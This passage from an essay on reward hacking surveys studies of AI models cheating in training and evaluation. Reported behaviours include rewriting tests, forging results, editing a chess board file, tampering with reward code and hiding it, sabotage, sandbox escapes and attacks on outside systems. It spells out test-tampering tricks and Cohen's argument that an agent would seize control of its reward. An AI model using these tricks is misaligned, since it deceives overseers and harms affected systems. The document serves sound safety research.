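| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, skipped or forged steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | Skipped or forged steps, tampering |

OpenAI's o3 is the only one of the thirteen models whose most common way of cheating was tampering. It cheated most often on the tasks that asked for a faster program (14.5%) and least often on the data pipeline (7.5%).

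Thaman reports each route's share of exploits only for all models combined. Skipped or forged steps made up 31% of exploits, leaked answers 24% and tampering 19%. The remaining quarter included special-casing, for which the text gives no separate figure. In the chart's caption, however, tampering is the second most common route. Before Thaman tightened the environment, 6.5% of all runs in the benchmark contained an exploit, so roughly one run in a hundred involved tampering.

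That estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. When a run fell into several categories, Thaman filed it under the most serious one, and tampering ranked as the most serious. Under the rules, any change to a file in the task folder also counted as attempted tampering, even if the edit was harmless.

How to classify the forged steps is a larger uncertainty. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. After reading the checking program and seeing that it checked only for plausible numbers and a model file, the agent submitted invented numbers and an empty file. The checker worked as designed, which suggests gaming. But the false report was also the checker's only evidence that the agent had trained anything, which suggests input tampering. I am inclined to call it gaming, because it is closer to giving a wrong answer than to rigging a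 sensor. Counting all such cases as tampering would raise tampering's share from 19% to 50%.

Thaman also linked steps into longer chains, where each step needed the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. This may make the honest route look riskier, though later steps are also harder.

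Where the models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of the exploits, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that relied on these justifications would have missed the other 28%.

### Training a model that can rewrite its tests

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested what happens when a model can tamper throughout its training. It trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. In one version, the models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the instructions suggested it.

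The margin was large. Without this access, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of a separate set of problems after training. Even if all its programs compiled, it would average only about

$$0.5 + 0.152 \times 3 \approx 0.96$$

per attempt, while a successful rewrite earned the full 3.5.

Training with access went through three phases, which Wu and Tang saw in five repeats for both models:

1. In about the first 10 of 200 training steps, many attempts rewrote the tests. Most earned little, because the new tests contained checks that the models' own solutions failed.
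2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with statements that only printed a message, so nothing could fail.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but it may have been more innocent. Programmers often write tests for their own code, and a test that your own program can fail is a poor way to cheat. The models may have begun with this normal habit, which training turned into tampering once some version of it earned reward.

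Wu and Tang then gave the trained models new problems and write access to the tests. The models that had trained with access rewrote the tests in 99.9% of attempts (Phi-4-mini) and 78.9% (Llama), while those that had trained without it did so in 2.5% and 1.9%. When the models could not access the tests, the tampering models solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, against 15.2% and 6.8% for the others. Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, ended up tampering in 79.0% and 75.2% of attempts.

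How much reward the models earned from correct solutions affected whether and when they went back to rewriting the tests. Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems and never went back, while Llama solved fewer of them and returned to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to tampering sooner.

These rates cover only tampering, because the experiment offered no other way to cheat. The models couldn't see the original tests, so they couldn't special-case them, and they had no project history to search. Wu and Tang deliberately made it possible to tamper with the tests and don't present this as a typical production set-up. The experiment therefore shows how completely tampering can take over when it is possible and honest work brings little reward, but not how often ordinary training makes tampering possible.

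### Rates for frontier models

Evidence about the strongest models comes mostly from evaluations after training. METR, which tests frontier models, found that models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of its tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed that they knew the user didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so a misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain their behaviour.

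METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its tests of o3, as The Decoder reported in *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*. In one test that timed the model's program, o3 replaced the timing functions with its own code, making the program appear very fast. This is reward input tampering, because the scoring rule stayed the same but received a false time. In another test, o3 found the correct values in the grader's working memory and returned them as its own. This is closer to copying the fix, because o3 read part of the reward process without changing it. METR's overall rate doesn't separate the two kinds.

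Not all newer models cheat less. In 2026, METR detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated before, according to Forkast.

The security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, not only coding, and averages the rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

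| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The agents attempted each variant of a scenario five times, so small differences mean little. A model that cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would have a rate of 0.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

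Gray Swan's headline rate combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That counts the same as tampering with the scorer, though the two have little in common. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% rate is therefore consistent with frequent tampering or almost none.

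Cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. In October 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, which covers tactics such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. Opus 5.5's rate in Gray Swan's comparison was 4.1%.

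*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, examines how models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. It reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the target and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed the restrictions of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. Models from two developers could therefore need different safeguards even if they cheat at similar rates.

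The only evidence from everyday use is anecdotal. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they leave out any tampering that users didn't notice.

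### A chessboard stored in a file

Editing a test is a fairly clear case of tampering, but a similar edit to another kind of file can be harder to classify. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, language models had to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

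The file can be seen as the board itself, since the game's position existed nowhere else. Editing it therefore changed the actual position, in a way that the rules of chess forbid but the computer allowed. On this view, the edit was an environment exploit, similar to the hide-and-seek agents pushing a ramp through a wall.

On the other view, the intended task was to win by legal moves, so the position that matters is the one those moves produced, and the file is only a record of it. Rewriting the file gives false information to whatever decides the winner, which is reward input tampering. The fake diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid worked the same way, because they raised the count without adding any diamonds.

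If the experimenters had kept their own list of moves and the grader had read only the file, the edited file would contradict the true position, and the edit would clearly be input tampering. If there was no such list, the environment reading seems better to me, because the edit changes the game itself and not just a report about it. Ward's description doesn't mention a separate list. A reader who cares mainly about the rules of chess could still reasonably call the edit input tampering.

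Either way, the study provides little evidence about how models choose between routes. The models had almost no chance of winning by playing, so the study, like ImpossibleBench, mainly shows what models do when honest work fails. It is also weak evidence that o3 would alter a scoring program, because the file o3 changed held the game it was supposed to be playing.

### Reward hacking without a reward

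Like the models in ImpossibleBench, the ones in these evaluations had finished training and had no reward to hack, except for Wu and Tang's.

Some writers therefore prefer the term "task gaming", as in the Alignment Forum post *Why do models task game*, because it describes what the model did without implying that the model was after a reward. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction, using "reward hacking" for the problem in training and "task loopholes" for the flaws that evaluators have to worry about. METR and AISI often just say "cheating".

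The argument for keeping the term "reward hacking" is that it points to where the behaviour may come from. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often pick up the habit in training, where passing a check earns reward even if the model hasn't done the work. Of DeepSeek's two related models, the one trained with reinforcement learning cheated far more, which fits this explanation. But the other cheated occasionally too, so a single incident of cheating doesn't show that a past reward caused it. Thaman uses the term for a different reason, to stress that the exploit targets the mechanism that measures the work.

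The choice of word matters most for predicting what an agent will do. An agent that pursues reward should stop cheating when cheating no longer increases its reward, but one that cheats out of habit may continue. The agents in Gui's sandbox kept searching for a fix that didn't exist, which seems more like habit, although they couldn't have known in advance that the search would fail.

The distinction between gaming and tampering also applies to benchmark graders, which turn events into a score as a reward process turns them into a reward. An agent can game a grader by exploiting what it doesn't check, or tamper by interfering with the grader itself. If there is no grader, as when somebody asks an agent to tidy up a disk, the agent can tamper only with the person's judgement, which it can do by giving a false account of its work.

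## Whether agents move on from exploits to tampering

An agent that only repeats what earned reward in training will mostly keep to the exploits it knows, but one that works out where its reward comes from and plans to get more will tamper once tampering looks like the better plan. Two arguments from 2022 differ on which kind of agent reinforcement learning produces.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, use a thought experiment that removes the usual difficulty of writing a good reward. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. An agent can't read the box directly, so somebody points a camera at the box, software recognises the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of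 the real world, so it has to learn from experience what produces its reward.

At least two explanations of its reward fit everything the agent has seen. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, which is nearer to the agent's own computation, the reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so the agent can't tell from ordinary experience which model is right.

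The agent can test them, however, by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera and seeing which number it receives. It would receive the number on the paper, because its reward arrives through the camera, and it would drop the distal model. The plan with the most reward would then be to control what the camera sees.

Cohen expects reward input tampering to be extreme. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he explains that just taping up a card would be a poor plan, because people would notice and switch the agent off. An agent that cares about reward far into the future gains a little whenever it makes interference less likely, even if it is already 99.9999% sure of full reward. It would therefore take control of every resource it could and use it to protect the camera from people and comets.

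The interviewers suggest teaching the agent the difference by putting false numbers in front of the camera during training and telling it that these don't count. Cohen answers that people have to tell the agent this through some signal, such as a button. The data then fits a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He thinks enough such complications might make the agent stop considering the proximal model, and he would like researchers to look into this.

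Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can have a reason to edit its reward function, but Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* calls this a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If the designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to model that function, so it never predicts that its actions could change the function. It must still model where its observations come from, so the camera remains a problem.

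### Six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay goes through one by one:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the cost of a test against the value of what it would learn.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the intended explanation of its reward over the one based on the physical signal.
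4. A test that separates these explanations is cheap.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that nobody can rule out on theoretical grounds, including taking control of its reward.
6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible, and here the opponent is the people trying to stop it.

The first four lead the agent to run the test, and the last two let it act on the result. Together they amount to the claim that reach, discovery and effort stop being obstacles once an agent is capable enough.

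A small calculation with invented numbers shows how assumptions 2 to 4 fit together. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, that the agent has $N$ steps left, and that it gives the proximal model a probability of $p$. It can spend one step holding up a card with a 1 on it. If the proximal model is right, it earns 1 instead of 0.6 in that step and every later one. If the distal model is right, it loses one step's work. The test is worth running when

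$$p \times 0.4\,N > (1-p) \times 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N > 1.5 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

An agent that gives the proximal model a probability of only 1% should run the test if it has at least 149 steps left. One that cares about just the next five steps should run it only if the probability is above 23%. If the probability is one in a billion, the agent needs about 1.5 billion steps. (The calculation leaves out the risk that somebody catches the agent, which would give it a reason to test in secret.)

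Cohen names cases in which the assumptions fail. A program that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its reward very simply, as the result of winning at chess. The rival explanation has to include a planet, a computer and a memory cell, so assumption 3 fails and the agent does not test that explanation. A short horizon undermines assumption 4, because the test takes up a larger share of the agent's time. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates assumption 2.

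He doesn't expect such exceptions to be universal. His essay considers agents capable enough to take over the world, built by people who make no special effort to avoid the six assumptions. He estimates a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every such agent, and describes his numbers as deliberately optimistic. They are his own judgements, and no experiment supports them.

### Reward as a training signal

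In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) objects to the idea that training an agent with reward makes it pursue reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza, for example, is a reward optimizer only if it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward.

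In 2023, he added that his argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't learn a model of the environment. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last part of the formula is the direction that makes the action more likely. $G$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The return only determines how far the parameters move. The policy doesn't need to represent the return and may never receive it as an input.

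Training directly reinforces only the actions an agent has tried, so an agent that has never edited its scoring code has never had that behaviour reinforced, however much reward it would have earned. The agent learns the habits that preceded reward, such as going where the pizza is. Turner describes reward as chiselling patterns of thought into the agent's network, and he doesn't think a reward function generally represents a goal.

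This also limits what we can infer from a formal incentive to tamper. Such incentives concern optimal policies, but training may end with a policy that is far from optimal.

An update that makes one action more likely usually changes the probabilities of other actions too, because they all depend on the same parameters. Rewarding a small cheat could therefore make a bigger one more likely, even if the agent never tried the bigger one in training. The formula doesn't determine whether this happens or how large the effect is, so experiments are needed to find out.

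### Where the two positions part

Cohen and Turner disagree about how an agent chooses its actions. Cohen's argument requires an agent that predicts how much reward each available action would bring and chooses accordingly. Turner denies that policy-gradient training produces such an agent by default. The agent might instead act on dispositions that past reward has shaped, without considering reward at all.

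Murphy's Nintendo program was built to plan over its own measure of progress, but an agent that has learned to steer a boat in circles may not predict its score at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* and the paper by Cohen and colleagues could therefore both be right about different agents. How many agents each paper describes is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

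The hard case is a very capable general agent trained with a policy-gradient method. Cohen imagines having one play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts at each game to find out what raises the score and its later ones to raise it. Some of his opponents replied that people do this by starting with an idea of what success looks like and adjusting it for the game. Cohen answers that if the score measures success, finding out what causes success and doing it is the same as finding out what causes reward and doing it.

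That seems right for the games, where the score may be the only clue to what the player should do. Cohen then argues, less convincingly, that an agent with this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too. But an agent could use a score to learn what a task is without preferring a forged score once the task is clear. Similarly, a student who checks the answer key to learn what an exercise requires may not want to alter the key. Cohen would probably say that the student has other goals, and the question is whether a trained agent would have any.

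Turner and his allies also point out that the brain learns partly from reward signals, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating those signals. Cohen thinks this shows nothing, because evolution also gave people innate drives. Sexual attraction, for instance, often appears before any experience that could have reinforced it. His point weakens the analogy between people and agents, but it doesn't show that agents without innate drives will pursue reward.

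Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. He used to argue that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it could know anything about reward. But language models have read about reward and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already sometimes reasons about what would earn reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. He also suspects that text about AI systems obsessed with reward could teach models to behave that way.

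He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer without some further push. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose a higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding test answers would not count, and neither would a model that people had told to maximise reward.

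OpenAI uses a broader definition. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. This definition includes models that Turner would not call reward optimizers, so evidence of reward-seeking in OpenAI's sense doesn't by itself refute him.

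### From flattery to rewriting the reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) is the earliest direct test of whether small cheats lead to tampering. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks, each of which rewarded a worse kind of cheating than the one before. In the first, the model earned reward for echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

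In the last task, the model had access to a version of its own code and could change how much reward it received. The researchers did not train it on this task. It rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward function in 100,000 trials. Given that result, its true rate is very probably below 0.003%, which would mean the earlier tasks raised the rate at least 45-fold.

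The result supports part of each position. The model sometimes tampered even though training never rewarded it for tampering, so rewarding small cheats can lead to larger ones. But it left the reward code alone in more than 99.8% of trials, although one edit would have given it a perfect score. Turner sees this rarity as support for his view. An agent of the kind Cohen describes would presumably have made the edit almost every time.

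Anthropic had also made tampering easy to think of by telling the model it was in training and giving it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. The researchers made no claim about how often models in everyday use would tamper. Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training away its flattery, the mildest cheat, reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it.

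### When test tampering spread to sabotage

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a larger experiment with some of the coding environments the company uses to train its own models. They began with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in these environments.

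The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes their report that, unexpectedly, other bad behaviour appeared at the exact point when the model learned to hack. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about malicious goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' values. It also attempted sabotage when the researchers used it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It did so about 12% of the time in one test on code for safety research.

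*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) describes three of the cheats from that study. A program can stop the testing software with a success code before it records a failure, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that makes failing tests show up as passes. All three corrupt the test result, so the model was already tampering with its reward during training. That study is therefore weak evidence about the step from gaming to tampering. It mainly tested whether a model that tampers with tests will also misbehave in other places.

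Others have since reproduced parts of the result with different models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated both versions of the experiment outside Anthropic and found some of the same spread. Hu and colleagues reproduced the cheating but not the tests for wider misbehaviour, using four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

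The researchers ran each program through two graders. The tricks could fool the first, while the second called the program directly and checked its answers. A submission counted as a hack if it contained one of the three tricks, passed the first grader and failed the second. All four models learned to hack even when their instructions didn't mention hacking and they knew of the tricks only from documents. In a separate experiment, the instructions described the tricks, and forbidding their use delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

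Hu and colleagues also found that an agent can pick up tampering without being rewarded for it. They gave other models ten passing programs as references, all written for different tasks by an agent that had learned to add the configuration file. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. References that used the success code had much less effect. The researchers suggest that a configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment that a programmer might reuse, while a sudden exit looks unrelated to the task.

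The models copied working code from a colleague, a route that neither side of the argument addresses in much detail. They hadn't needed to discover the trick in training, as Turner's reasoning would suggest, or to form a theory about the source of their reward, as Cohen's would. So the training history of an agent that works with others is a poor guide to which exploits it will use.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

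In Anthropic's 2025 study, the researchers added a line saying that reward hacking was acceptable to the model's training instructions, a technique they call inoculation prompting. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, this cut the wider misbehaviour by about 75–90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

The rewarded actions were nearly the same with and without the line, so the cheating alone can't explain the sabotage. The line changed how the cheating related to the instructions. A model that cheats without permission is breaking a rule it recognises, and training strengthens whatever made it willing to do so, whereas a model with permission is only doing what its instructions allow. Similarly, in earlier work, language models that learned to write insecure code became malicious in general, but learning to write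 it for a user's cybersecurity class need not have that effect, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts.

If permission works because it changes what the model believes about cheating, teaching the same belief in another way should also work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 of ImpossibleBench's unsolvable coding problems, with instructions that hinted at the available cheats.

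The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. They may have changed what the model could say about reward hacking without changing how it understood its own actions. Alternatively, the permission may need to be present when the model cheats, so that training reinforces obeying the instructions. The results are consistent with both explanations, and with the possibility that different documents would have worked better.

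### A model that misbehaves when it sees a grader

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real environments that were known to be hackable, and called the result Hacker-Opus. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others to be hackable.

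The researchers then put Hacker-Opus into simulated cybersecurity evaluations, in which another language model invented the response to every command, so nothing Hacker-Opus did could affect a real system. Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it also tried to take over the grader. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site seemed real and then attacked it.

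Outside these simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before the extra training, it had never launched an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Some of the scenarios were based on real incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR concluded in August that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

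When there was no clear grader, or no way to gain by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus behaved well. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help an ordinary user plan an attack and to "go rogue" when encouraged. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. They found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current task.

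This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like Turner's reward optimizer. In its written reasoning, the model expressed a strong desire for a high score, and its attacks involved long sequences of steps that look more like planning than habit. But Turner has warned that a model can mention reward for several reasons, for instance as loose shorthand for doing well. The researchers also chose environments for their flaws, so the result doesn't fully meet his condition that the behaviour come from standard training.

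The experiment may still resemble ordinary training more than its design suggests. When Anthropic reviewed its own environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. In February it had undone three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

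The evidence fits Cohen's account less well. He expects an agent with a long horizon to avoid suspicion until people can no longer stop it, and he doubts that his argument applies to less advanced agents, since people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad. Hacker-Opus cared only about the current task but still attacked other systems. A short horizon may make an agent less likely to plan a takeover, but it didn't make Hacker-Opus safe. It may have made the model more reckless, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to avoid being shut down later.

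### Why the two Anthropic studies differ

The studies from 2025 and 2026 began from the same worry and found different patterns of misbehaviour.

| | 2025 study | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A pretrained model that knew about particular cheats | An Opus-sized model that launched no unauthorised attacks |
| Training | A selection of real coding environments | 80 real environments chosen because they were hackable |
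| Main tests | Questions about goals, requests from bad actors, work on real code | Simulated cyberattacks, tasks with and without a visible grader |
| Misbehaviour without a clear grader | Widespread, including sabotage of research | Little or none found |

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist offers one explanation in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from training to everyday use, but goal-directed cheating that takes many steps doesn't, because hacking a website doesn't help with most things people ask for. He bases this partly on his daily use of models that cheat on benchmarks but had never tried to deceive him or attack anything. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested a different division, between automatic graders that a model can hack and looser, human-like ones that it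 can only flatter.

Both ideas fit Hacker-Opus, but neither easily explains the model from 2025. Its sabotage was deliberate rather than reflexive, and it happened during work that had no obvious grader.

A better explanation for both is that training strengthens whichever general tendency best accounts for the cheating, which depends on the model's earlier training and its instructions. The 2025 model had not yet learned to behave like a particular kind of assistant, and it identified its tricks as cheating. The simplest tendency that would produce them may have been to work against its developers, which also includes sabotage. When the model had permission to cheat, a harmless tendency to follow instructions was enough to produce the tricks. Hacker-Opus probably started with a more settled character. It then trained in 80 environments that had little in common except a score, so it could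 learn to do whatever the grader rewards without changing how it behaved elsewhere.

In another 2025 experiment, the researchers gave their misaligned model the usual safety training with chat-style questions. It then behaved well in similar conversations, but Particle.news reports that it still misbehaved on coding and agentic tasks. Safety training in one setting and rewarded cheating in another had produced a split much like the one in Hacker-Opus.

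This explanation came after the results, and the *Shallow Beliefs* experiment counts somewhat against it, since documents that described cheating as acceptable should also have made a harmless tendency more available. The studies also differ in their starting models, environments and tests, any of which could be the cause. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests barely reveal that anything is wrong with Hacker-Opus, so it may misbehave in ungraded settings in ways nobody has found. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train both starting models on both sets of environments and give all four resulting models the same tests, with and without a visible grader.

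## Closing exploits by changing the objective or the environment

A model that earns reward for small cheats may go on to larger ones, so even harmless exploits are worth closing. A designer can close them by changing the objective or the environment, but either change can go wrong, as the invented game of Tetris shows.

### Charging for the pause

The agent in that example had stacked its pieces badly, so playing on was worth −8 and pausing was worth 0. If the trainer ended the game after 100 more steps, the value of playing on would hardly change, because the agent almost always loses before then.

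The obvious repair is to charge the agent an amount $c$ for every paused step. Pausing to the end now costs $100c$, so playing on is better when

$$-100c < -8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 0.08$$

This assumes that the agent sticks to one plan. Deterring an agent that can change plans midway from pausing takes a larger charge. Playing loses an average of 0.4 per step, so when few steps remain, pausing loses less than playing on. With a charge of 0.1, the best plan is to play until about 60 steps are left, if the game lasts that long, and then pause. Pausing is a mistake at every point only if the charge is above 0.4.

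A designer might instead subtract $y$ from the reward at every step, paused or not, perhaps to hurry the agent. Playing on lasts 20 steps on average, so it is now worth $-8-20y$, while pausing is worth $-100y$. The agent can also lose on purpose at once, which incurs a penalty of 10 but ends the per-step penalties.

| Charge on every step | Play on | Pause to the end | Lose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
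| 0 | −8 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −9 | −5 | −10 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.2 | −12 | −20 | −10 |

With a penalty below 0.1 the agent still pauses, and above 0.1 it loses the game on purpose. No penalty size makes playing to the end the best plan, because the penalty applies to the intended behaviour as well as the exploit.

### What other repairs invite

Without the Start button, the agent can only play on, for −8, or lose at once, for −10, so it plays on. But the agent needs Start to get through the Nintendo game's menus, so the trainer would have to begin each game. Pausing can also be useful, as when Murphy's program paused Bubble Bobble to wait for a better plan. And the agent may find another way to stall, such as turning a piece forever in a version of Tetris where turning delays its landing.

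The designer could instead keep the button and count only unpaused frames toward the 100-step limit. The agent could then no longer use up its steps by pausing, but it could still leave the game paused forever, and the result would depend on how the trainer scores a game that never resumes. If the trainer ends the game and records 0, pausing is as good as before. If it records a loss, pausing is worth −10 and playing on is better.

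Rewarding completed rows helps only if the agent can complete them. Suppose each row adds $w$ to the existing rewards, and the agent completes one row on average before it loses. Playing on is then worth $-8+w$, so $w$ must be more than 8 for playing to be better than pausing. A reward that large nearly equals the penalty for losing, so the agent may go for a row even when the attempt will probably end the game. If the designer rewards only completed rows and removes the loss penalty, an agent too weak to complete a row has no reason to prefer playing to pausing.

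### Bonuses that don't pay for going in circles

Designers often add smaller rewards along the way because a reward for the final result alone can be too rare to learn from. This is called reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues blame reward shaping for the circling boat in CoastRunners, because the added rewards changed which policy was best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the best policy alone. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. For moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the agent receives the bonus

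$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. For a loop through three states, the bonuses add up to

$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + [\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_3)] = 0$$

Every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the same happens in a loop of any length.

For the boat, the potential could be the number of targets currently knocked over. The boat would get +1 for each of the three targets it hits and −1 whenever one reappears, so a full circle would earn 3 − 3 = 0. Under the game's own scoring, the boat keeps the 3 points. A potential could handle the regrowing shields in StarCraft the same way, by taking back the team's reward for shield damage as the shields recover.

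The terms still cancel when $\gamma$ is below 1. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the first and last states. If the last state has a potential of 0, every policy that starts in the same state collects the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who wants this guarantee without knowing anything about the environment has to use a bonus of this form, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the reward.

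### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so any flaws in the designer's original reward remain. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, the boat will still circle under any potential-based shaping, and in the Tetris example pausing will still be best. To fix the boat, the designer would have to base the original reward on finishing the race and reward hitting targets only through a potential. The theorem also doesn't cover bugs in the environment.

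*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual safeguard at the end of an episode is to set the potential of every final state to 0, with a similar rule for time limits. Suppose a Tetris designer uses minus the height of the stack as the potential, without discounting, and sets it to 0 only when the agent loses. Starting from an empty grid, a lost game collects a total bonus of 0, while a game still paused at height 18 when time runs out collects −18. The shaping therefore unintentionally favours losing over pausing.

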